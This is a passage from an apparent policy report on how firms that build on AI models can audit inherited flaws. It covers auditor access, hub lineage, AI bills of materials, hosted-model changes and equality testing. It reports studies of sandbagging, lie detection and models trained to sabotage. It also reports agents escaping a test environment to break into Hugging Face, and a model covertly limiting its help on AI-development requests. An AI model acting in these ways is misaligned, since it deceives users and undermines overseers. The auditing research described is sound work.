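Goyal and colleagues help to explain why the studies disagree. They varied access, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's own analysis model, and found that the most useful resource depended on the flaw. When the task was to estimate how differently a small classifier treated two groups, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the analysis model was reasonably large. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference in outputs, so the outputs already contain the evidence. A software company checking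 whether its assistant serves Welsh speakers as well as English speakers has much the same problem, so it needs graded messages more than access to the model's weights.

Another task was to detect a supplier that answers an auditor's question with the model's response to a different question. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions could do no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries. Seeing the model's internal activity helped because that activity is harder to fake consistently.

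The third task was to detect lies by large language models, scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts but no internal access scored 0.90 on average, slightly less than the 0.92 it scored with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer. Even with full access and all the data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies absent from the detector's training data. A provider that supplied a ready-made lie detector would need to say which kinds of lies the detector was trained on.

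Talking to a model may be enough to find a flaw it doesn't hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a researcher working with an automated auditor correctly classified five models within two hours. Three of them had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to conceal it. The automated auditor alone flagged only one of the three, because its averages and summary obscured the evidence. The researcher found the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. He audits Anthropic's real releases, so a newcomer might have needed longer, but an integrator can use the same method by reading its assistant's worst replies as well as checking its average score.

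### A ladder of access

The ladder below draws on a classification in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The classification is meant for outside specialists who test for dangerous abilities, but most of it also applies to integrators.

| Access | Inherited flaws it helps to find | What the provider risks |
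|---|---|---|
| Queries | Frequent errors in the integrator's own cases; unequal results between groups | Customers copying the model's behaviour or extracting training text |
| Output probabilities | Rare errors, and correct answers that the model nearly got wrong | Clues to the model's size and design |
| Fine-tuning | Hidden abilities; safeguards that further training would remove | Leaks of methods for removing safeguards |
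| Weights and internal activations | Concealed behaviour, hidden triggers, the part of the model at fault | Theft or reconstruction of the model |
| Training data | Missing languages, biased or harmful content, test questions that leaked into training | Loss of trade secrets about choosing and cleaning data |
| The provider's test records | Known weaknesses, gaps in testing, scores that depend on a safeguard | Exposure of unfixed weaknesses and hazardous details |

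Output probabilities are the chances that a model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose the assistant must say yes or no to a question about a refund and gets it wrong 1% of the time. The software company would have to ask the question about 2,500 times to estimate that rate with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. If the provider returned the probabilities, the company could read the rate from a single query. Probabilities reduce the number of queries less for long replies, because a long reply can be wrong in many different wordings.

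The last two rungs concern information about the model, and a provider can grant them without any of the others. Test records come in several grades. The lowest is a yes-or-no assurance, as when OpenAI told the evaluation group METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. The middle grade gives methods, sample sizes and margins of error, and the highest includes complete reports and transcripts. The software company would need at least the middle grade to learn whether the laboratory had ever tested refusals in Welsh.

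Charnock and colleagues think that one kind of access generally cannot replace another, but Goyal and colleagues find that it sometimes can. They differ mostly because they consider different flaws. An auditor who collects enough outputs will see a gap between two groups, but is unlikely to find a hidden trigger with any practical number of queries.

Time also limits what auditors can do at any level of access, as it did in the sandbagging game. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. They say evaluators usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones in a few weeks or less.

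### The case against relying on queries

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries alone leave too much unexamined. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so auditors test the ones they think matter and can miss failures in the rest. Queries can prove that a failure exists, but not that the model has none. If 500 Welsh messages produce no wrong bill, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.6% at the usual 95% confidence level, and even that limit applies only to messages like those 500. Thousands of ordinary messages could miss a fault that appears only after an unusual phrase.

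Casper and colleagues also object that queries test the system only as a whole, so grading the Welsh replies would not show what caused the bad ones. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

Internal access could in principle provide evidence that a flaw is absent. One example is a model suspected of telling users what they want to hear. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had professed liberal or conservative views, the model could hardly be tailoring its answers to those views. But an auditor can only report that the classifiers it tried failed, which doesn't establish that all others would. The probes in the sandbagging game also show how hard such evidence can be to interpret.

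The later experiments weaken the practical case for internal tools more than the argument about queries. Someone with the weights can also run every test that needs only queries, so deeper access cannot reduce what an ideal auditor would find. But in the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, the automated auditor often ignored useful tools, followed false leads from noisy ones, or saw the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. In two-thirds of the attempts that offered plain text completion, the auditor never used it.

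*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries produce evidence about the actual system, work on any type of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues say, because the paper does not settle when an audit needs deeper access.

Even minimal access is often unreliable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists very low query limits, mid-test updates that invalidate results, and providers that switch without notice to a weaker or compressed model when demand is high. An integrator's right to send test queries is worth much less if the provider can change the model during the test.

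### Security, cost and supervised access

Providers have reasons to be cautious about giving access. Charnock and colleagues note that output probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's internal dimensions, and that access to activations and gradients (signals showing how small changes would alter the output) makes it easier to reconstruct parts of the model. Evaluators who work for several laboratories could carry knowledge between them. Safeguards against these risks take staff time, and some laboratories lack people with the right experience. Casper and colleagues reply that a laboratory's own employees may be the greater risk, since competitors regularly try to recruit them. That comparison is less reassuring when the access goes to integrators, which far outnumber professional auditors and may compete with the provider or buy from its rivals.

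Supervised access, which researchers usually call "structured access", is a compromise in which outsiders run approved procedures on a model without being able to copy it. Casper and colleagues describe three ways to arrange it:

- The provider builds an interface through which auditors can fine-tune the model or inspect its activity while the weights stay on its servers. Commercial fine-tuning services already do part of this.
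- Auditors receive a mock model and mock data, develop their tests on those, and send the tests to the provider to run on the real ones.
- Auditors work at the provider's premises in a secure room, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites.

None of these removes the need to vet requests. A small sample of weights may be harmless, but certain combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore propose a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests. Encrypted or sealed computing environments might reduce the need for trust, but Charnock and colleagues say these are still too inefficient and cumbersome for reliable use at scale. They think providers could already give evaluators output probabilities and let them fine-tune models without much risk.

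Supervision can also leave the supplier with too much control. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. An integrator negotiating alone would probably get worse terms, but some have legal backing, since EU rules provide for technical access by makers of high-risk systems and banks have audit rights over technology suppliers.

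A right to deeper access would still do little for a firm that lacks the skills to use it. The people in these experiments were specialists, often with tools they had prepared beforehand, and they still made serious mistakes. Automated auditors may reduce the skill required, but most of the evidence about them comes from flaws that researchers planted. The researchers already know what these flaws are, and the flaws may leave clearer traces than a weakness spread through ordinary training.

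A small software company would probably gain more from a fixed model version, cheap bulk queries and the laboratory's test records than from a copy of the weights. An independent auditor, working under supervision, could search for hidden flaws on behalf of many integrators at once, so the provider would have to give access to only one team instead of thousands.

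## Public model hubs and the tracing of flaws from parent to child

A firm that downloads an open model gets deep technical access, including the weights, but often gets little information and may have nobody to ask. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) counted 3.03 million models in September 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for sharing models. Developers can download a model, alter it and upload the result as a new model. The makers of the two versions usually have no supply contract, only whatever licence came with the files, and they may never have heard of each other.

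People who use the hub call the original model the parent and the altered one its child. A developer can make a child by fine-tuning the parent, quantizing it, merging it with other models, or training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes its behaviour. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped these relationships among 1.86 million models. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were quantized copies and five fine-tuned, and only two of the fine-tuned ones had children of their own. A product built on a descendant in the last generation could inherit a flaw from IBM's model through several other developers' uploads.

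### Unsafe files and how far they spread

The best evidence on how flawed models spread concerns flaws in the model files. Many models come in pickle, a Python file format that can hold instructions as well as numbers. A computer that opens a pickle file may run those instructions, so a malicious file can take control of the machine. The security company Protect AI scans models on Hugging Face for malicious instructions of this kind, for hidden changes to a model's structure that alter its output when a trigger appears, and for unsafe operations that run while the model is in use.

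Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied all 16,977 models that Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. They searched for the models' exact names on GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, and in Spaces, the applications that Hugging Face hosts. They identified parent and child models from the tags uploaders use to declare which model theirs came from.

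| Where the flagged models turned up | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Source code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 projects |
| Projects that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 projects |
| Parents of other models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 children with 22,963 downloads |
| Applications in Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 projects and 82 Spaces and had 24 children. Only four of the children used safetensors, a safer format that stores no instructions. The others still used the old format, and Protect AI had not scanned most of them.

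Warnings appeared only on the flagged model's own page, so a developer whose program fetches the model by name would not see them, and neither would someone using one of its children. Ordinary software has tools that check a project's components against lists of known vulnerabilities and alert the developer. Nguyen and colleagues say that AI models have no mature equivalent. Among the recurring patterns they found in code from 817 projects, none checked where a model came from or whether its file was intact. In 553 places, the code would load a flagged file without adequate protection. About half of these used loading functions that offered no safeguard against malicious pickle files, so the developers had none to switch on.

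These figures measure exposure, not attacks. A model's name in a program does not prove that anyone ran the model, and the model mentioned most often was a test model from Hugging Face. Nguyen and colleagues also don't separate developers who adopted a model after its warning from those who already used it, or compare flagged models with similar unflagged ones, so their numbers cannot show whether warnings deterred anyone.

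Unsafe files also spread less through inheritance from parent to child than through direct use in applications. The flagged models had 530 declared parents, of which only 57 were flagged. This suggests that the makers of the child models introduced many of the unsafe files themselves, although some parents may not have been scanned. For the same reason, the count of 43 flagged children of flagged models is probably too low.

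Flaws in a model's file are easier to trace and repair than most of the flaws an integrator worries about. A scanner can look for dangerous instructions in any model's file, and converting the file to a safe format removes them. A flaw such as poor Welsh in the model's output would remain after the conversion, and no scanner of this kind would detect it.

### How a lineage record would carry a warning

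To warn the makers of a model's descendants, someone has to know which models those descendants are. Wang, Iranzad and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, propose a "unified model record", a structured file that lists a model's parents, datasets and evaluation results and that both people and software can read. Each record has a version number so that it can be updated as the model and its ancestry change. A community of volunteers would maintain the records in a central index, as volunteers already do for software packages.

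The linked records form a provenance graph. Each model or dataset is a point, and arrows run to each model from everything used to make it. A merged model has several parents, but no model can be its own ancestor, so software that follows the arrows from a flawed model will eventually reach all its recorded descendants and stop.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the graph with Llama-VID, a model that captions short videos. Its makers built it from several open models. Models that combine vision and language often reuse components such as image encoders, which turn pictures into numbers, and each component has its own parents and training data. If a dataset behind one component turned out to contain private medical images, someone would mark the dataset's record. The software would then follow the arrows from the dataset to the component, to Llama-VID, and to anything built on Llama-VID, and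 would notify the owner of each. The makers of Llama-VID would get the warning even if they had never heard of the dataset.

Without such records, the search is slow. Wang and colleagues looked for models built on PLIP, which links pathology images to text and was trained partly on Twitter posts. They found four published healthcare models that used it. Reviewing each downstream model took at least two hours, and the whole investigation took more than 60 hours. They were concerned about Twitter's changing rules on data use and about LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images from which PLIP's developers had taken 32,000 images. In 2023, researchers at Stanford found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B.

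The PLIP case also shows why a warning should give the size of the risk. Even if the collection of some five billion images contained a thousand illegal ones, a random selection of 32,000 would have less than a 1% chance of including one. PLIP's developers wanted pathology images, so the real chance was probably lower. A graph that sent the same warning to every descendant of the collection would mostly alert people with nothing to fix. The graph also could not show whether a flaw had survived fine-tuning in a particular child.

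A more basic weakness is that some links are never recorded. If developers recorded four out of five links, and the gaps fell at random, a warning would reach a descendant four steps away only 41% of the time ($0.8^4 \approx 0.41$). The family trees that Hugging Face already shows depend on tags that uploaders supply. Records of training data are especially incomplete. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) began with about 152,000 models, mostly ones that at least one user had "liked". They could identify a training dataset for only 26% of them, even counting datasets declared by a model's ancestors.

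The unified model record is still a prototype with just over 50 public records. Its design would suit integrators particularly well in letting a company keep a private record of its own product, link it to the public records of the models it is built on, and receive warnings without revealing what the company had built. For a rented model, the graph might stop at the laboratory's name, because Wang and colleagues do not try to make closed providers disclose how they trained their models.

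### The AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials is an ingredient list for a model or a whole AI system. It extends the software bill of materials, which companies use to find out whether a newly discovered vulnerability affects their products. It records a model's lineage, among other things.

The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries have issued official guidance. *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2025) set out the idea and a rough list of contents. In May 2026 the working group followed it with 50 "minimum elements" in seven categories, to supplement the usual list for software (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026).

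| Group | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The record itself | 10 | Author, date, digital signature |
| The whole system | 9 | Components, flow of data between them, intended area of use |
| Models | 13 | Producer, version, hash, licence, training methods, lineage |
| Datasets | 10 | Origin, content, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware needed to run the system |
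| Security | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, links to known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Resistance to attack, uptime |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, so an integrator can use the hash to confirm that it downloaded the model the record describes.

The list has very little about how a model behaves, and no element for accuracy, fairness or the refusal of harmful requests. A model's known limitations share a single descriptive entry with its capabilities and lineage, and the performance indicators concern security and reliable operation. The working group considered and rejected an element for how independently a system acts. These choices fit the list's cybersecurity purpose.

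The guidance is also voluntary. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that a list whose elements are described as "not mandatory" cannot serve as a minimum. They consider some entries, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. The two most widely used file formats for bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, can already record models, datasets, lineage and licences, but there is no agreement on which of these facts every supplier must provide.

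*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examines how much of this information the hub can supply now. The study used a free tool to generate CycloneDX records for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each and to score each record's completeness out of 100. The average was 54, but even a model with the lowest level found in every category would have scored 46.6. The tool itself fills in basic facts, such as the record's serial number and format, which count towards the score.

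The individual fields are more informative:

| Field | Share of models with an entry |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

The tool found no entries for intended use, ethical considerations or performance metrics for any of the almost 98,000 models. This probably reflects a failure of the tool, since the sample included well-known model families whose makers publish test results. The gaps therefore include both information that developers left out and information that the software could not find. Similarly, an integrator cannot tell from an empty field whether the information exists somewhere else.

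Developers documented their models better when they had also published research. They listed technical limitations for 49% of models that came with both a research paper and a named dataset, compared with 7% of models that had neither.

### Documentation and licence terms lost on the way down

Even good documentation for a parent may not reach its descendants. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of models had a model card, the hub's standard descriptive page, and that the median card had about 240 words. Cards tended to get shorter from parent to child and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Developers also tended to list fewer languages for the child, with a strong drift from multilingual to English only. These lists show what developers claim to support, not what a model can do, but a firm that needs a model to handle Welsh should still check the parent's card as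 well as the child's.

Licences are the closest thing the hub has to a contract between one developer and the next, and some require documentation. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) describes the licence for an open programming model. Anyone who shares a modified version must pass on the same or similar use restrictions and provide a model card at least as good as the original. If every developer complied, no child model would have a worse model card than its parent.

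Many models have no licence. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) covers 1.7 million models, and almost 650,000 of them had a licence. About 12% of the licensed models used responsible-AI licences, which restrict harmful uses.

Restrictions also tend to disappear as models move into products. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from datasets to models and from models to more than 136,000 software projects. Only 20.7% of non-commercial dataset licences led to a non-commercial licence on the model. Only 0.4% of applications built on models with AI-specific use restrictions had a licence of that type. In 35.5% of all steps from model to application, developers replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

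A change of licence is not always a breach, because a developer may be free to license her own code differently as long as she includes the model's original terms. The 0.4% figure therefore exaggerates the problem. The 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues is more direct evidence because it searched for the required text. It covered permissive licences, which usually require only that people who redistribute the work keep the licence text and the copyright notice. Of the models labelled with such a licence, 95.8% lacked the full text. Even when a model included both the text and the notice, only 5.75% of the applications built on it preserved its notice. If developers so rarely pass on a few lines of copyright text, a duty to pass on test results is unlikely to work without enforcement.

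The hub can enforce inherited terms when it chooses. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed a fine-tuned model that imitated the singing of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Its staff cited the licence of one of the model's components, which banned political use. However, that model had attracted attention, which a missing list of limitations is unlikely to do.

### Mentions of the EU AI Act

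The EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them since August 2025, with partial exemptions for open-source models. The EU has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues examined whether these rules had changed what people write on the hub. They collected 4.2 million descriptive pages for models, datasets and Spaces, searched for references to the Act, and had two people classify every match.

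Only 1,394 pages mentioned the Act, or about one in 3,000. Of the 1,012 model cards among them, 94% contained statements about compliance or responsibility, typically a sentence or two. Some owners said their model complied, and others said compliance was the user's job. Few described any steps taken to comply. One owner claimed the Act did not cover a model because its training had used too little computing power, mistaking a threshold in non-binding guidance for part of the law.

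The low count is weak evidence of non-compliance, because many models on the hub are not general-purpose and a developer can publish everything the Act requires without mentioning the Act. The content of the statements is more worrying for integrators, because "Users are responsible for compliance" gives a firm a duty without any of the information it needs to carry it out.

User complaints did not fill the gap. Fifteen discussions reported possible violations, but one person had started ten of them, and other users reported that person as a spammer in three.

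### What volunteers could reasonably provide

Many people who upload models are unpaid. A student who fine-tunes a model over a weekend cannot spend 60 hours tracing its ancestry or test its refusals in several languages, and she may have no way to find out what data the parent was trained on. If the law treated her as a commercial supplier, she might stop sharing her work, and integrators would then lose a free model without getting any more information.

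Much of a useful record would take the person uploading a model almost no time. The hub could calculate the model's hash, detect its file format and ask the uploader to confirm the parent. It could then copy the parent's licence and known limitations onto the new page. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues propose automated checks and templates of this kind, modelled on GitHub's security alerts. Licences look especially suitable for automation. A tool that Jewitt and colleagues built in 2025 could suggest a compatible licence in 86.4% of the conflicts it found in applications, so most of those developers could have complied by choosing different terms.

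Warnings could also be automatic. Nguyen and colleagues found that many software frameworks rely on the same few functions to download and load models. A warning built into those functions would reach developers when they downloaded a flagged model, without any work by the uploader.

Automation makes facts easier to record, but it cannot supply facts that nobody has established. Erfan and colleagues generated almost 98,000 records by machine, but they could not determine a model's limitations that way. Adding more fields to the records would not solve this problem. Friedman and Leiserson warn that unclear requirements could lead companies to spend money collecting data that does little to reduce risk.

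Major organisations, like volunteers, leave out information. In Jewitt and colleagues' 2026 audit, only 1.5% of these organisations' models and datasets had both the licence text and a copyright notice. These organisations have the resources to do better, and their models often have the most descendants. A thorough record from IBM, including test results and known weaknesses, could help the makers of all 146 models descended from the Granite model if the hub passed it on.

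The firm that puts a child model into a product would still be responsible for testing it. Unlike the student, the firm expects to earn money from the product.

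## Hosted models that change or disappear beneath the products built on them

A firm that rents a hosted model relies on whatever the provider is running at the time, whereas downloading an open model would let it keep the exact copy it tested.

When a customer asks the water company's assistant about a bill, the software company's program sends a request to the provider. The request contains the customer's message, the software company's instructions, the name of a model and a key that identifies the software company's account with the provider. A filter may screen the request, and the provider may add instructions of its own. A router then passes the request to one of many servers that run the model. The server calculates how likely each possible next word is, at whatever numerical precision the provider has chosen, and sampling software picks one. This repeats until the reply is complete.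 The software company sees the reply and a few facts about it, such as why the model stopped.

An integrator can usually hold only the model version constant. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind each model name never change, but says that the router, safety filters and sampling software can, and that these updates occasionally cause "minor differences in observable behavior". Some older names are instead aliases that move to a newer version when one appears, so the weights can also change for an integrator that uses one.

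### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude made some of its replies worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the faults in unusual detail.

The first began on 5 August, when a router started sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work among servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got many bad replies and others none.

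The second fault, a configuration error that began on 25 August, put Thai or Chinese characters into some English replies and obvious errors into some code. It lasted three days for two models and eight days for a third.

The third fault came from mixing 16-bit and 32-bit precision in calculations. Parts of the system could therefore rank different words as most likely, and the most likely word was sometimes dropped from consideration. Anthropic had patched this in December 2024. In August 2025 it removed the patch because it believed it had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic does not report what share of requests the second or third fault affected.

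Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's change to the servers. Anthropic's tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. It fixed the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

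An integrator would have been even less likely to find the routing fault. Suppose the assistant normally gets 5% of Welsh billing questions wrong, and the wrong servers doubled that to 10%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall error rate would be 5.04%, rising to 5.8% in the worst hour. A test of 500 messages has a standard error of about one percentage point, so it would probably have missed either increase. The stray characters were much easier to detect, since a simple program could flag Thai script in a reply to a Welsh customer.

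The fault also varied by host, so the service differed between platforms even if the model's weights were identical. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic's developer documentation at the time described models with the same date in their names as identical on all platforms, and told developers they could "rely on" this for stable performance.

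Anthropic reported the routing fault on its status page after fixing it. The notice, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on 9 September in *Anthropic status* (2025), gave the dates and the models but said only that "a small percentage" of requests were affected. The figures came in the postmortem, which Anthropic linked to on 17 September in *Model output quality* (2025).

A duty to report faults promptly would have helped customers little for most of August, because Anthropic did not yet know what was wrong. Continuous testing of the live service might have found the fault sooner, and Anthropic has since promised to do it. The postmortem gives Anthropic's customers no way to find out which of their replies were affected. If each reply had come with a record of the server configuration that produced it, the software company could have identified which of its own customers might have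 received a wrong answer and written to them.

### Deliberate changes in 2026

A comparable episode in spring 2026 involved the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster. On 26 March, it released an update meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it at every turn instead, so Claude kept losing the reasons for its earlier actions. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited most final answers to 100 words. It had found no harm in weeks of testing, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April.

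Some customers cancelled their subscriptions, and others told Fortune (2026) or wrote online that they no longer trusted the company's account of the problem. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building products on Claude, but not the API, so integrators that called the model directly and wrote their own instructions avoided all three. A list of changes to default settings and built-in instructions would have helped those using the kit, as would the option to stay on the previous version. Anthropic had announced the first change inside Claude Code, but the second was a bug, which a list of intended changes would have missed and which Anthropic took more than a week of investigation to find.

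Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In the system card, a document that laboratories publish with a new model, it disclosed that Claude would identify requests related to developing leading language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. Willison reported that Anthropic apologised after an outcry. The company told Fortune that it would now visibly route such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and give API customers a reason for each refusal.

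Few integrators develop leading language models, but any firm that gets a poor answer has to consider whether a hidden limit caused it. Even when switches between models are visible, they can contaminate evaluation data. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log, so testers had to search the logs to find which answers came from Opus 4.8.

The filter can also change while the model's name stays the same. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced a stricter filter that would flag more harmless programming requests. A product tested in early June could therefore have had more of its requests blocked in July, with no change to its own code or to the model's weights. Anthropic gave notice, but an integrator would also need to know how often the new filter blocks requests like its own. Integrators could measure this themselves if providers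 let them try a new filter before it took effect.

### Model Equality Testing

An integrator cannot inspect the provider's servers, but it can test whether the replies have changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical question about two samples of text. The test has three steps:

1. Collect the samples. The tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to a trusted reference and to the service, and collects several replies to each prompt. For an open model, the reference can be a copy of the published weights. For a closed model, it has to be the service itself at an earlier date.
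2. Measure the distance between them. The tester takes pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same character. The average count is $\bar{k}_{PP}$ for pairs within the reference sample, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ for pairs within the service's sample, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ for pairs with one reply from each. The distance, a form of what statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy, is

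$$D = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

3. Decide whether the distance could be chance. The tester shuffles the replies between the two samples many times and recalculates $D$ each time. If the real distance is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the two sources differ. When they are in fact the same, this rule raises a false alarm about 5% of the time.

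Suppose replies from the reference match each other at 20 positions on average, replies from the service match each other at 22, and mixed pairs match at 18. Then $D = 20 + 22 - 2 \times 18 = 6$. If the sources were the same, all three averages would be similar and $D$ would be close to zero. If only three of 1,000 shuffles gave a distance of 6 or more, chance would be a poor explanation for the difference.

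In simulations with 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4%. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies a model's text.) This version of the test compared tokens, the word fragments that models work with. For the many services that return only finished text, the test can compare characters instead, but that version was less sensitive. It still detected every replacement of one model by another, except between closely related Llama models, where it succeeded about three times in four.

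Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven services, from five of the companies, did not match the weights Meta had published. They included all four of Perplexity's services. One of these was about as far from the true model as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could alter the output. Liang is a co-founder of one of them, Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper declares this interest and reports that Together AI did not see the results before publication.

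These services have probably changed since 2024, so the results are better evidence of what hosts can do unnoticed than of what they do today. Testing even the most expensive service on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar. But a difference doesn't always mean lower quality, so an integrator that finds one still has to grade replies to its own customers' messages. On programming tasks, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores.

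The test is much better at detecting changes that affect every reply than faults that affect only some. If a share $s$ of requests goes to a different model, the distance is $s^2$ times what it would be for a complete replacement. Anthropic's routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests, which would produce less than 0.01% of the full distance. At its peak it affected 16%, which would produce 2.6%. A firm running the test every day would probably have missed the fault.

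*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the test to sellers with more reason to cheat, the "shadow APIs" that unofficially claim to provide well-known models. It combines the test with fingerprinting, which identifies a model by its characteristic answers. The two methods broadly agreed. At one seller, for instance, the outputs sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official ones on both mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

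If an integrator builds on a closed model and doesn't save replies when it first tests its product, it has nothing to compare later replies with. The provider could fill this gap by publishing a few thousand replies collected at release, together with the prompts and settings used. Settings matter more now that integrators control fewer of them. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic removed from its newest API version the options that adjust how randomly the model chooses words.

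### Access withdrawn without warning

Belo, the Argentine firm whose case Davis and colleagues cite, lost its access to Claude on 17 April 2026. Anthropic's email to the firm, reproduced in Business Today's *Never put all your eggs in one basket* (2026), said that automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals" of usage policy violations. It named no specific breach and linked to an appeal form. Pato Molina, Belo's chief technology officer, complained publicly that the firm had lost its integrations and past conversations as well as the model. Anthropic restored access after about 15 hours and said the suspension had been a false positive. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) notes that nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the appeal or the publicity led it to restore access.

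Davis and colleagues call the 60 or so accounts "downstream", but Tom's Hardware describes them as the accounts of Belo's own employees, so the firm was mainly a user of Claude in this episode. An integrator could lose access in the same way, and its customers would then lose their service too. Windsurf, which sells a programming tool, is a closer example. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the capacity it supplied to Windsurf with less than a week's notice, according to a web page on changes to Anthropic's terms.

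Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025, archived by ConductAtlas (2026), let it suspend a customer if it reasonably believes the customer has broken the rules. They also exclude liability for any resulting losses, including lost data and profits. A provider needs to be able to stop a real attack immediately, without warning the attacker in advance. Belo would still have benefited from a specific reason, a deadline for a human to review its appeal, and a way to retrieve its data in the meantime. Anthropic could have provided all three without delaying the suspension.

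Sometimes a provider cannot warn its customers because it had no warning itself. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to deny foreign nationals access to that model and a related one, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban. Access returned on 1 July.

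Requiring Anthropic to give notice could not have prevented this interruption. An integrator's best protection was a second model that it had already tested with its product. Anthropic's other models remained available, but a second supplier offers more protection against a suspended account, though it also costs more. Molina pointed out that several providers mean more training and more integrations to maintain. An integrator would also have to repeat its Welsh tests on both models after every change. Banks can rely on financial regulation when they negotiate exit and continuity terms, but most small software companies cannot.

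### What providers promise about versions and retirement

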